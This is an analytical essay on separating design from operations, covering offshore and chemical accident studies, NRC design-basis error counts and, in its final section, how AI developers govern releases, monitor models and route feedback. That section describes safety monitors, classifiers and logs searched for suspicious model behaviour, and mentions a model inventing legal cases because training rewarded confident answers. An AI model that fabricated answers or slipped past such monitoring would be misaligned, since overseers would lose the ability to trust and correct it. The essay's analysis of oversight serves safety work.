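Jerry Busby, an engineering researcher at the University of Bath, led a reanalysis of offshore accidents for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems* (Busby, Hughes and colleagues, 2003) draws on 59 incident reports from an HSE database and four reports on major accidents. It starts from the idea that people rarely solve a problem alone. A fitter relies on a drawing, a colleague's example, the shape of the part and the way the job is usually done, and each of these contains somebody else's solution.

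For each report, the researchers drew a diagram of the causes, identified whom or what people had relied on, and inferred what those people must have assumed. They found about 30 kinds of assumption, which fell into three groups: that the equipment was sensibly designed, that the organisation had made proper arrangements, and that everyone involved knew what they needed to know.

In one incident, a crane operator was taking instructions by radio when the channel failed without his knowing, and he missed three messages telling him to stop. He assumed the silence meant that nobody had anything to say. A design authority that hears nothing from a site can easily make the same mistake.

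In another incident, staff had to clear an area before radiography, which uses dangerous radiation. They sent someone to look for people and made a loudspeaker announcement. Both precautions failed, probably because those responsible for each thought the other was more effective. The organisations that checked the Nimrod's safety case seem to have relied on one another in a similar way.

A fitter also installed part of a blowout preventer, a device for sealing an oil well, the wrong way round, and it failed during a blowout. The fitter had apparently assumed that a part that could go in either way would work either way. Under the American reporting rule for aircraft, a manufacturer could perhaps class a mistake like this as improper maintenance, but Busby also saw it as a reason to look at the design.

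Designers also took things for granted. In *Distributed Cognition and Human Factors Failures in Operating and Design Processes*, an early account of the same project, Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2001) describe a platform whose designers had relied on existing standards to divide it into compartments and on experience with ships to estimate wave forces. They did not foresee that the platform might partly capsize and stay for a time in a position where the crew could not launch the lifeboats. Somebody had also added a fitting to the main structure after the original stress analysis. The fitting violated the assumptions of that analysis, but nobody noticed this or repeated the analysis. In the case of the fitting, knowledge failed to pass from one designer to another, so closer contact with the crew might not have helped.

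In another accident, an undersea explosion was followed by a gas release and a fire. The hoses involved were probably past their useful lives, and had not been replaced because nobody had specified how long they should last. The designers understood what a hose needed to do its job, while the crew knew how roughly it was treated and could inspect it. If the designer sets no limit on a hose's life, the crew may be too busy to check its condition. But any limit depends on a guess about conditions at sea, and the crew may stop inspecting a hose they expect to replace anyway. Busby and colleagues saw no foolproof answer, and noted that designers and operators often cannot keep up a continual dialogue.

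### Mistaken beliefs on both sides

In a related project, Das, Chung and colleagues (*Developing a Database to Alleviate the Presence of Mutual Misconceptions*, 2001) analysed 50 accidents on ships and offshore platforms and in process plants. They looked for pairs of mistaken beliefs, in which designers had misjudged operators and operators had misjudged the design. They counted maintenance staff and managers as operators.

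The worked example is an explosion at a chemical plant where glycerol reacted with ethylene oxide. The mixture had to be above 115 °C to react and below 125 °C to be safe. When the operator added the ethylene oxide, the pressure rose, which showed that the reaction had not started. The operator concluded that the contents were too cool, changed the setting of the automatic cut-out and added heat until the gauge showed 200 °C. There was still no reaction. The operator then realised that a valve at the bottom of the reactor was shut, so the chemicals had not been circulating, and opened it. The chemicals reacted violently, bursting the reactor and injuring two people.

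An alarm should have warned that nothing was flowing, but it was out of order. The temperature gauge was also misleading, because its sensor was close to the circulation pump, which had overheated while running against the closed valve.

Das and colleagues attributed four mistaken beliefs to the designer: that nobody would run the plant with broken instruments, that operators would heed the warning signs and diagnose the fault correctly, that direct measurement of conditions in the system was unnecessary, and that the reactor could not explode. The managers thought they did not need to keep the key instruments working. The operator may have believed that the designer would have made any really dangerous action impossible, in which case each was relying on the other's judgement.

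HSE's *Mutual misconceptions between designers and operators of hazardous installations* describes these misconceptions as central to many accidents and incidents. It offers a simple process that operators can use to test their beliefs about a design, and that designers can use to test their beliefs about operators.

The researchers inferred all these beliefs from accident reports and did not question the people involved. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the operator might have forgotten the procedure for the valve. Busby and colleagues thought a plausible inference would be useful for preventing further incidents, and were not trying to prove what had caused each one they studied. Such inferences are a reasonable basis for a list of things to check, but they are much weaker as evidence that false assumptions cause accidents, because neither the two projects nor the inquiries looked at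 installations where people made the same assumptions and came to no harm. The factory study has fewer and less serious cases, but its researchers could ask the engineer why he hadn't mentioned the screws.

### A list of other people's mistakes

The offshore researchers turned their results into a software tool. A user chooses a kind of assumption, reads short accounts of accidents in which people made it, and fills in a form with any problem that comes to mind, who should deal with it and by when. Designers can instead start from a set of guidelines. One is to expect that staff will accidentally leave alarms switched off, and another is to predict the habits operators will develop to save effort.

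When time is short, users can start with the most common assumptions, though Busby and colleagues warn that these did not necessarily cause the greatest losses. The most common was that equipment had been left complete.

Leveson's lists, by contrast, record the particular assumptions behind one design. The tool could complement them, because an account of somebody else's accident may alert designers to an assumption they didn't know they were making, which they could then write down. It could also help operators in design meetings, who sometimes push favourite concerns and can't easily tell whether their own experience is typical. But the engineers would not have learned about yellow circuit boards from any list of past accidents. At best, a list might have prompted them to ask how much the boards varied.

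Hardly anyone had used the tool when its developers described it in 2003. Early critics said that it would suit only workplaces where people believe they can change things, and that its guidance for designers was not concrete enough. It also adds work to the existing hazard reviews. Pinder (2015), in *Barriers to the application of Ergonomics/Human Factors in engineering design*, a literature review for HSE, found that managers may refuse to pay for human factors work if they expect little financial benefit, and that fixed timetables are another obstacle. A voluntary checklist like this one would presumably face both obstacles.

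### Closeness and independence

The factory study gives the best support for site visits. At two to three hours each, its 61 trips come to between 122 and 183 hours of driving, or roughly five to seven hours per problem. That is reasonable for a nearby factory, but a manufacturer with aircraft on every continent could not visit the site of every fault and would have to choose. A good candidate for a visit is a report that makes no sense to the designers, particularly if they are about to blame it on user error.

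Who visits the site also matters. The engineer noticed the loose screws because he expected them to be tight, and an auditor who didn't know the design might have overlooked them, as the users did. But the designer also has the strongest motive to find that the design is sound. In the factory this did little harm, because the machine kept misplacing parts until somebody corrected the real fault. When the danger is a rare accident, a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for years.

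On another visit, the engineer responsible for the measuring machine found the cause of some false readings and changed the software before she left, which is good service in a factory. At a nuclear plant that followed ONR's rule against bypassing the design authority, she could still have investigated on site but would have had to wait for approval before changing anything.

Joint reviews by designers and operators look less promising if held at head office, since discussion solved so few of the factory problems. Tyre and von Hippel advise managers to consider where a team meets as well as who is in it. In a review held beside the machine, the designer could see what the operators had not mentioned, and the operators could ask what the designer was looking at.

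The evidence for rotating staff between design and operations is indirect. An engineer who had spent a year in the factory would probably have known that some boards were yellow, and an operator on loan to the laboratory might have mentioned it on first seeing the camera. Neither would have foreseen the thinner film. John Carroll's research at nuclear plants, on which Schein drew, suggests that managers need this experience too. But rotation can supply knowledge without leading to a decision, as when Masao Yoshida moved from TEPCO's headquarters to Fukushima.

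A long posting may also change an engineer's loyalties. In 2016 and 2017, Monteiro and colleagues sat in on meetings, interviewed staff and read internal documents at an oil and gas company that left most safety decisions to its local business units. They chose the company to find examples of the harm decentralisation could do, so their fieldwork illustrates Hopkins's argument for central engineering lines but doesn't really test it.

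Monteiro and colleagues make the useful point that people want more from a boss than pay and promotion. They also want approval and want others to see them as making a valuable contribution. An engineer who spends three years at a site will probably come to want the site manager's good opinion, even if head office writes the appraisal. Monteiro and colleagues favour having the site's safety manager answer to head office but provide technical services to the site manager, which keeps the safety manager close enough to see the work. They also note that respected experts at head office can influence a site without formal power over it, but that a company can't count on this when a decision is expensive.

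Leaving safety to the people closest to the plant can also be dangerous. Monteiro and colleagues cite the Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima, which found that TEPCO never included a severe accident in its list of risks. The company explained that its on-site plant department was supposed to handle nuclear safety, so it did not belong in the records of the central risk meetings.

Short, repeated visits may be a better compromise than long postings. The factory engineers went to look at a machine and then returned to colleagues who had no stake in that week's production. The factory study can't show whether such visits would preserve an engineer's willingness to refuse a request, because the engineers were there to make the machines work and the users wanted the same thing.

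## Counts of design errors and how they were found

A reactor's emergency cooling system, unlike the factory machines, spends nearly all its life on standby, so it can have a design error for 30 years without causing the crew any problems. Regulators and researchers have counted hundreds of such errors, and some also recorded how they were found. These records give some idea of how much a design authority can learn from operations and how much it has to search for.

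### What American plants reported

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1275, volume 14, 2000) covers 1985 to 1997. American rules at the time required licensees to tell the NRC if they found a plant seriously degraded, outside its design basis, or in a condition that nobody had analysed or written procedures for. The NRC called these design-basis issues. The rules also covered potential failures, so a licensee had to report a pump that might not have worked in an accident even if there had been no accident.

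Plants filed over 3,100 such reports in the thirteen years. In 1997 alone, the 110 operating plants filed 1,975 event reports of all kinds, and 563 of them, or 29 per cent, involved design-basis issues. (The NRC counted a report once for each reactor it applied to, so a fault in two identical units counted twice.)

Licensees often gave several causes for one issue. Design errors dating from the original licensing contributed to 70 per cent of the 563 issues, poor procedures to 28 per cent, human error to 23 per cent and later modifications to 14 per cent. Forty-four of the plants had obtained their licences by 1974, so an original error found at one of them in 1997 had been there for at least 23 years. These older plants averaged 6.1 reports each, compared with 3.6 for the newest group. The NRC thought missing or less rigorous design information partly explained the difference, which fits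 the IAEA's warnings about lost design knowledge.

### Why the count nearly tripled

Plants reported 194 design-basis issues in 1995, 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997. Original design errors contributed to 70 per cent of the 1997 reports, or 394, which is about twice the number plants had filed for all causes in 1995. These errors had been in the plants since they opened, and reports of them rose because people were now looking for them.

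The search for design errors intensified after problems emerged in 1995 at several plants, including Millstone in Connecticut. The NRC began to doubt whether owners were running their plants within the design basis. Millstone's three units filed 183 design-basis reports between 1990 and 1997. Only one of these was an accident precursor, meaning an event or fault with at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage.

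In October 1996 the NRC wrote to every licensee, asking how it kept its plant within the design basis and how well its methods worked. The agency also asked about specific weaknesses and, in early 1997, began a new programme of engineering inspections. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts filed four design-basis reports in the seven years to 1996 and 17 in 1997, after its owner had reviewed the design basis in response to the letter and NRC inspectors had then done their own inspection. The national count had also risen earlier, from no more than 184 a year to 254 in 1988, just after the NRC introduced detailed inspections of safety systems.

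Between 1995 and 1997, plants that received more hours of engineering inspection also tended to report more issues, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Inspectors also spend more time at plants where problems have already appeared, so the effect of inspection on reporting explains only part of this correlation. The correlation excludes plants with five or fewer reports, so it does not describe the whole industry well. Total inspection hours fell in 1997 while reports rose by half, so much of that year's increase probably came from the licensees' own reviews.

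Twenty plants reported no design-basis issues in 1997, and 13 of them had received less than the median number of inspection hours. This is weak evidence that less inspection led to fewer reports, because 13 or more of the 20 would fall below the median about 13 per cent of the time even if inspection made no difference. More revealingly, design teams that the NRC sent to four of the 20 plants found some possible issues, which were still awaiting review when the inspections ended. Many of the 20 also had designs similar to those of plants that did report faults.

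Licensees did not report everything that inspectors found, either. From 1990 to 1993 the NRC carried out 75 inspections of electrical systems and identified 620 design-basis issues, about eight per inspection. When analysts compared these findings with the event reports, many seemed to be missing from the reports. At Maine Yankee, 18 findings from a cooling-water inspection were still unresolved in 1996 and did not appear in event reports. The plant had no effective programme to keep its heat exchangers as clean as the safety calculations assumed, so its estimate of the cooling could have been wrong even if it had measured the river temperature accurately.

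Plants also had a reason not to search thoroughly for design errors. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that thorough inspections often led plants to report more issues, and that those plants then tended to receive lower engineering ratings. Most of the plants with many reports in 1997 had previously received good ratings, sometimes apparently because inspectors had not looked closely. The car company Schein describes made the same mistake when it punished the team that disclosed its problems early.

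### Review, routine work and luck

The NRC sorted the 563 reports from 1997 by the activity that had brought each issue to light.

| How the issue came to light | Reports | Share of all 563 | Share of the 357 with a stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee did not say | 206 | 37% | – |
| By chance, through an operating problem or routine work | 119 | 21% | 33% |
| Licensee's review of the design basis | 113 | 20% | 32% |
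| Follow-up to an NRC letter or notice | 70 | 12% | 20% |
| NRC staff found it | 41 | 7% | 11% |
| Follow-up to an industry initiative | 14 | 2% | 4% |

Deliberate searches, shown in the last four rows, account for 238 reports. Some licensees did not say how they found their issue. If they all found it by chance, searches account for 42 per cent of the total, and if they were all searching, 79 per cent. Ordinary running and routine work therefore revealed between 21 and 58 per cent. Even at 42 per cent, searches found many errors that operations would have missed.

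The 70 follow-up reports are an example of pooling. The NRC could describe one plant's problem and ask all the others to check for it, without waiting for a second case. This was sometimes slow because some licensees took several years to recognise that a published problem applied to them.

Some design errors can't be detected in normal operation. In August 1996, the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut was found to have pumps that might not draw water properly from the containment sump, the low point where water collects after a major leak. The pumps draw from the sump only after a serious accident, so the crew could have run the plant faultlessly for decades without learning of the problem. The NRC estimated the chance that this fault could have led to core damage at about one in 9,000.

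Tests can help find design errors, but their results depend on the conditions. *Design Errors in Nuclear Power Plant* (Taylor, 1974), a study from the Danish research centre Risø, describes an emergency cooling system at an American reactor that repeatedly shut itself down during tests in September 1971. Its instruments seemed to detect too much steam in the pipe that fed it. Engineers checked the records and found that every successful test had taken place when little steam was flowing in the main steam line. The failed tests had taken place at about 90 per cent of full flow, which disturbed the measurement.

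The error spoiled the tests, but the system would have kept running in a real emergency because the main flow would have stopped within about five seconds. An error that was dangerous only in an accident would have passed every test, and someone could have found it only by comparing the test conditions with the accident conditions.

### How serious the errors were

The NRC screened 449 of the issues from 1997 for risk, leaving out 114 that concerned fires or earthquakes because its methods for those were too uncertain. It judged 99 of the 449, or 22 per cent, potentially significant. In 13 of the 99, equipment had actually failed or fallen short of its requirements, and in the other 86 it might have done so under some conditions. None of the 99 coincided with a real need for the affected equipment. The screening was cautious, and the NRC expected closer analysis to show that many of the 99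 were not significant.

Most of the 563 design-basis issues reported were minor, and by the stricter test only three were accident precursors. But there were only five precursors of any kind in 1997, so design-basis issues were involved in three of the five events that came closest to an accident.

About 8 per cent of design-basis issues were precursors in 1991, compared with 0.5 per cent in 1997. The increase in reports explains part of the fall. If plants had filed only 194 reports in 1997, as they did in 1995, the three precursors that year would have been 1.5 per cent, still far below 8 per cent. The NRC suggests that years of reviews had already found many of the worst errors. This is plausible, although the agency had also changed its models and its criteria for choosing which events to analyse.

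In *Causes and Significance of Design Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, commented on a draft of the study. The committee concluded that design faults revealed by operating experience made a limited contribution to risk, and recommended narrower reporting criteria to spare licensees paperwork that did not improve safety.

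The committee's concern about paperwork was reasonable, but narrower criteria would also reduce the count without correcting any designs. A design authority may need to know about an error that is harmless at one plant, because the same false assumption could matter more at another. The committee's conclusion about risk covers only known faults.

### Four databases compared

In *Summary report of events related to design deficiency*, Stručić (2017) examined 774 events for the European Commission, working with a French and a German safety institute. He looked for weaknesses that dated from the design phase, before the plants started up. An international database run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency supplied 297 of the events; 218 came from Germany, 156 from the US and 103 from France.

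In the international database, design errors were most often discovered through events with actual consequences. The share discovered this way grew between 1990 and 2013, while the share found through surveillance and reviews suddenly dropped. Reviews, maintenance and similar work found a much higher proportion in the three national databases, and reviews alone found more than half of the American errors. Stručić considered the American, French and German approach more adequate and thought some other countries might need to encourage design reviews.

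Stručić's figures may exaggerate the contrast. The international database contains reports that may be relevant to plants elsewhere, and a national authority is probably more likely to report a burst pipe than a corrected calculation. The share of errors found through events can also rise without any increase in the number of events. Suppose countries report 100 errors, 40 found through events and 60 through reviews. If they later have the same number of each but report only 30 of the review findings, the share from events rises from 40 per cent to 57 per cent (40 out of 70). Stručić also chose his cases for the lessons they offered, and kept only about half of the 581 international reports he first retrieved.

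Almost half of the American cases involved what he calls unanalysed conditions. Typically, the designers had overlooked something that could start an accident or a way safety equipment could fail during one. For example, a ventilation system might become unbalanced when the emergency diesel generators started. He gives two possible reasons for the high American share, stricter reporting rules and a stronger review process, but the data can't separate them.

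One of his recommendations is to use training simulators to look for faults in instruments and controls, by simulating an accident combined with a separate equipment failure while other equipment is out of service for maintenance.

### How many accidents start with the design

Other researchers have started from accidents and counted how many involved a design error. In *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, Kidam and Hurme (2012) of Aalto University in Finland found at least one design error in 224 of 284 accidents (79 per cent). They counted a design error whenever the accident report recommended a change to the process or to its designed operating procedures. About 41 per cent of the changes were to things other than hardware, such as settings, manuals and emergency plans. By this definition, the instruction that Babcock & Wilcox failed to send its customers before the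 Three Mile Island accident would have corrected a design error.

The definition goes back to J.R. Taylor, who had used a similar one at Risø in 1974. It is easy to apply, since a researcher needs to know only what changed afterwards. But Taylor warned that it would bias the results, because plants often repaired a broken part or replaced it with an identical one without finding out why it had failed. Such cases are not counted even when the design was at fault. The definition can also overcount errors, since a careful owner may improve a reasonable design after an accident. Taylor also noted that engineers catch many serious design errors while commissioning a plant, and these never appear in operating statistics.

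For *Learning from major accidents to improve system design*, Moura, Beer and colleagues read investigation reports on 238 major accidents in industries from oil refining to aviation. They checked each report for 53 possible factors and found a design failure in 157 accidents, or 66 per cent, more than any other factor. In one refinery accident, a worker thought he had closed a valve because its handle lay across the pipe, which normally means "closed". The valve was open, and the explosion that followed injured six people. The handle's square collar could be fitted in any position, so Moura and colleagues recorded a design failure. They also recorded poor maintenance and weak quality control, along with several errors of observation and reasoning because the worker had a correct position indicator in front of him.

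They found that about 73 per cent of operators' mistaken actions occurred alongside a design failure, and considered the two closely related. The relationship may be real, but design failures appeared in 66 per cent of all the accidents, which is only modestly lower.

In aviation, Defense Daily's *Study* describes research at Eurocontrol, the European air navigation agency, which traced the root cause of more than half of accidents to design. Boeing had examined 230 accidents and estimated that better design would be an appropriate way to prevent 20 per cent of them. Both figures could be right, because the first concerns the causes of accidents and the second concerns ways to prevent them. For instance, an accident may begin with a confusing display, even if training is the quicker and cheaper way to prevent another.

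| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kidam and Hurme | Accidents after which the report recommended changing the design or procedures | 79% of 284 |
| Moura and colleagues | Accidents with a design failure among the contributing factors | 66% of 238 |
| Eurocontrol | Accidents with a root cause in design | More than half |
| Boeing | Accidents that better design would be an appropriate way to prevent | 20% of 230 |

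Kidam and Hurme also cite Kinnersley and Roelen (2007) and two later studies for the claim that design-stage errors cause between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents and incidents in several fields, including aviation, railways and nuclear power. The range is wide partly because ideas of what counts as a cause differ. In earlier work, Kidam and Hurme found that design made up only about 25 per cent of the factors contributing to chemical accidents. This is compatible with their 79 per cent, because most accidents have several contributing factors. Attitudes have also changed. They recall that many designers in the 1970s refused to accept the term "design error", and studies from before the mid-1980s attributed only about a quarter of accidents to design.

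These studies, like the accident inquiries, leave out plants that had no accident, but the NRC's figures partly make up for this. In 1997, 90 of the 110 American plants reported at least one design-basis issue, and none of them had a serious accident. When design faults are this common, an investigator who looks hard enough after an accident will probably find a fault, even if it didn't contribute to the accident.

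### What the counts can say about separation

The NRC study is good evidence that a plant can operate for decades with design errors that its crew cannot notice. A design authority that waits for operational feedback will miss many of them, however good its relations with the site. It also needs people to recheck the calculations and ask what would happen in an accident, which requires knowledge of the design more than daily contact with the plant. This supports having a strong design authority, but doesn't show that it has to be separate from operations, since engineers in a joint department could do the same reviews if somebody protected their time.

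None of these studies compares organisations that separate design from operations with organisations that combine them. The NRC's database listed each plant's age, region, reactor supplier and architect-engineer, but not how its owner divided the work. The closest thing to evidence about this division comes from the NRC's design inspections, which found that some licensees had revised a calculation without fully working out its effects on operating and test procedures, while others had changed those procedures without checking that the assumptions in the design calculations still held. The NRC did not count how often these failures to pass information between design and operations occurred, or where.

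Comparing plants by number of reports would penalise the most candid ones. It would be fairer to send the same outside team to each plant for the same number of hours and see how many of its findings the owner already knew about. If the team found 20 errors at each of two plants, and one owner already had 15 of them on file while the other had five, the first owner would seem to know of three-quarters of its errors and the second a quarter. Both estimates would probably be too high, because errors that are hard for the owner to find are likely to be hard for the outside team to find too.

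## How AI developers divide training from deployment monitoring

An AI model can rest on a false design assumption, just as a reactor can. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American health systems used to allocate extra care. Its developers trained it to predict what each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients in the US spend far less on healthcare than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed it because the mistake was in their choice of what to predict. The hospitals held the medical records that contained the evidence.

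For a large AI model, the design authority is whoever can change the training objective (what the training process rewards), the behaviour specification (a written account of how the model should act) or the conditions for release. The operations staff are the people who monitor the model in use, at the developer or at a business that builds a product on it. AI companies publish much more about who approves a release than about who sets the objectives or reads the monitoring results.

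### Who approves a release

Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, staff experts at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assess the risk of catastrophe and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, after deciding. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on comparing its own risks with those competitors already create.

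British nuclear inspectors would probably approve of a named officer, but they might worry about how many jobs the officer has. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees it and approves decisions under it. The other decision-maker, the chief executive, also answers for revenue and release dates. Staff who suspect a breach can go to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member.

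Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

OpenAI issued this version in April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can therefore pause training as well as hold back a finished model.

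Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels at which the company has to respond. The February 2025 edition left approval of the response to corporate governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the framework also includes safety cases.

These documents assign decisions to senior people and committees, but an outsider can't learn from them which team chooses the training objective, which team reads the monitoring results, or how soon the trainers have to answer a report.

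Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has announced that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run the models, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic therefore has distinct training teams, and people move from them into monitoring. They bring knowledge of the reasons for the design, which a monitoring team could easily lack.

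### Who watches the models

Monitoring starts before a model reaches any customer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated checks on how staff use the company's models, checks during training and testing, and controls that block an action before it happens. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

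Anthropic's policy goes further for models that could automate AI research. The company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The AI would also look for training that departs from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published behaviour specification. An auditor could then compare what the trainers did with what the company said it wanted, which a nuclear inspector can do only by sampling.

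Anthropic (2026) still has on its website an October 2024 plan for monitoring customers' use of its models. Under the plan, fast classifiers, models that sort text into acceptable and suspect, would check prompts and answers as they appear, and slower monitoring would review the answers afterwards. The company would regularly update the fast classifiers using findings from this monitoring, testers and outside bug hunters.

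This feedback loop is short, but it changes only the filters, not the model. Similarly, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA gave pilots a new instruction while MCAS stayed the same. Filters can be a good remedy for requests that nobody should answer. They help less when, for example, a model invents legal cases because its training rewarded confident answers. Fixing that problem requires changing the training, and a filter that hides most of the bad answers makes that work look less urgent.

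| Step | What the developers have published | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automated checks on use by staff and customers | How much use the checks miss |
| Report | Ways for staff to report a breach of policy | How monitoring results reach the training teams |
| Interpret | Staff experts at Anthropic, an advisory group at OpenAI | Whether the people who trained the model take part |
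| Decide | Chief executives, senior officers and company councils | Who can withdraw a model at short notice |
| Return | New filters, delayed training, restricted release | How long a change to the model itself takes |

### The businesses in between

Many people use a model through a product from a company other than the model's developer. A bank or hospital that deploys a model writes instructions for it, connects it to internal records and chooses who will use it. The deployer therefore operates the model and also acts as a small design authority for the product.

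The developer may see the prompt and the answer, but not what happens next. If a nurse spots a wrong dose in the answer and corrects it on the chart, the model's log shows an ordinary conversation. The correction becomes operational feedback only if the hospital reports it to the developer. The maps of the Nimrod's fuel leaks apparently stayed with the servicing staff because there was no arrangement for passing them on.

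Anthropic's revised usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, sets conditions for deployers. In health, law and finance, they need a person with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. Where Claude controls physical equipment, a qualified person must monitor it and be able to stop it. These rules make the human oversight assumed in the design a contractual obligation.

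Kroll and colleagues distrust this kind of arrangement because it shifts hard decisions, and the blame for them, to the people with the least control over the system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a cyclist whom both the automated system and the safety driver had missed, and prosecutors charged the driver. People who only supervise a machine become complacent and lose track of what it is doing.

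*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) adds that human review fails if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A contract can grant authority fairly easily, but giving reviewers enough time is harder. If a clinician reviews 100 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, the clinician will see an average of one dangerous recommendation every ten working days, and will probably read the last few hundred of those 1,000 less carefully than the first.

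The split is even wider for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer receives no logs unless someone volunteers them, and it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models and for the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide on loans or job applications. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, although makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

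A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. This is stricter than the American aviation rule, under which the time starts when the manufacturer makes its own determination. The code is also close to ONR's principle of independence, because under it each company should have an executive who supports and monitors its handling of these risks and is not also in charge of research or product development.

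The rules for high-risk systems would do more to connect deployers with developers. Deployers will have to monitor the system, keep its logs, appoint competent people to oversee it, and tell the supplier and stop using it if they find a serious danger. But the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, feedback from a bank or employer depends largely on contracts and goodwill. Even afterwards, a bank will report to whoever supplied its lending system, and that supplier may not have trained the model inside it.

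Companies have started to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California's AI law and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic has a similar document, but Nathan Calvin complains that nothing in it binds the company's internal use of its models. As with a nuclear plant's two safety cases, staff may update one document and forget the other.

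### The argument from past disasters

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting as NASA did before the Challenger accident. It draws four mechanisms from the accidents involving Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof on to those who urge caution. People take past success as proof of safety. The division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, and outside overseers gradually lose their independence.

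AI companies compete to release models, treat a release without incident as evidence that the next will be safe, keep safety and product staff in different parts of the organisation, and write the rules they judge themselves by. A team that tests a model for dangerous behaviour may record a problem but have no power to delay the release.

Barkett and colleagues would give the power to halt a release to people who do not report to the managers who want to ship it, and would require the company to answer safety objections in writing. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework fully meets the first condition, because the chief executive or the leadership makes the final decision on both safety and release.

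Kroll and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of disasters. They stress that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, so a model's good test scores are weak evidence that the hospital or bank using it is safe. They also argue that established safety methods can be applied to AI, even though it is new.

The historical cases don't all support the argument equally well. Barkett and colleagues describe Three Mile Island as a case in which safety information never reached people with the authority to act. But Bert Dunn's warning did reach the department at Babcock & Wilcox that wrote to customers, where it stalled because nobody made a decision. That favours their remedy of an independent power to halt over improving the flow of reports. Both papers also choose organisations that had disasters, so their cases don't show how many others worked under the same pressures and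 had none.

Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence fits the normalisation of deviance but would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at when a company's safety policy changes. The policy should change when the company discovers something about safety if it is learning, and loosen when competitors advance if it is normalising deviance.

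Anthropic's policy shows how hard this test is to apply. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 rewrite and openly gave a competitive reason: if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the same rewrite introduced Risk Reports, and an April amendment let the Trust request outside reviews of them.

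In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may produce better tests, but a NASA engineer who widened the accepted range of seal damage could have sounded just as reasonable. An outsider would need to compare results from before and after the change to tell whether the tests improved.

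### Where AI feedback is faster

The analogy with older industries is weakest on how quickly reports arrive. If a fault appears once in every million conversations and a service handles ten million a day, the developer can expect ten cases daily. Even if it notices only one in ten, it will wait on average two days for its second report. The imaginary design authority with 100 sites, hearing of the same proportion of cases, had to wait ten years for its second.

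When a model runs on the developer's own servers, a correction such as new instructions or a new filter can reach all users the same day, except customers who have chosen to stay on an older version. A bad correction also reaches everyone at once, which is a good reason to release changes in stages and to require evidence of safety before each one.

Interpreting the flagged conversations is a bigger obstacle. Suppose there are ten real cases among 10 million conversations a day, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the real cases but also wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000. Each day it flags nine real cases and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who read 200 of these at random would find a real case every five or six days. If a more capable model first discarded 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept all the real cases, staff could read all of the remaining 109 or so conversations.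 Anthropic's 2024 plan included a second stage of this kind. The calculation assumes that somebody has already thought of the fault and built a monitor for it, and more traffic does not remove that need.

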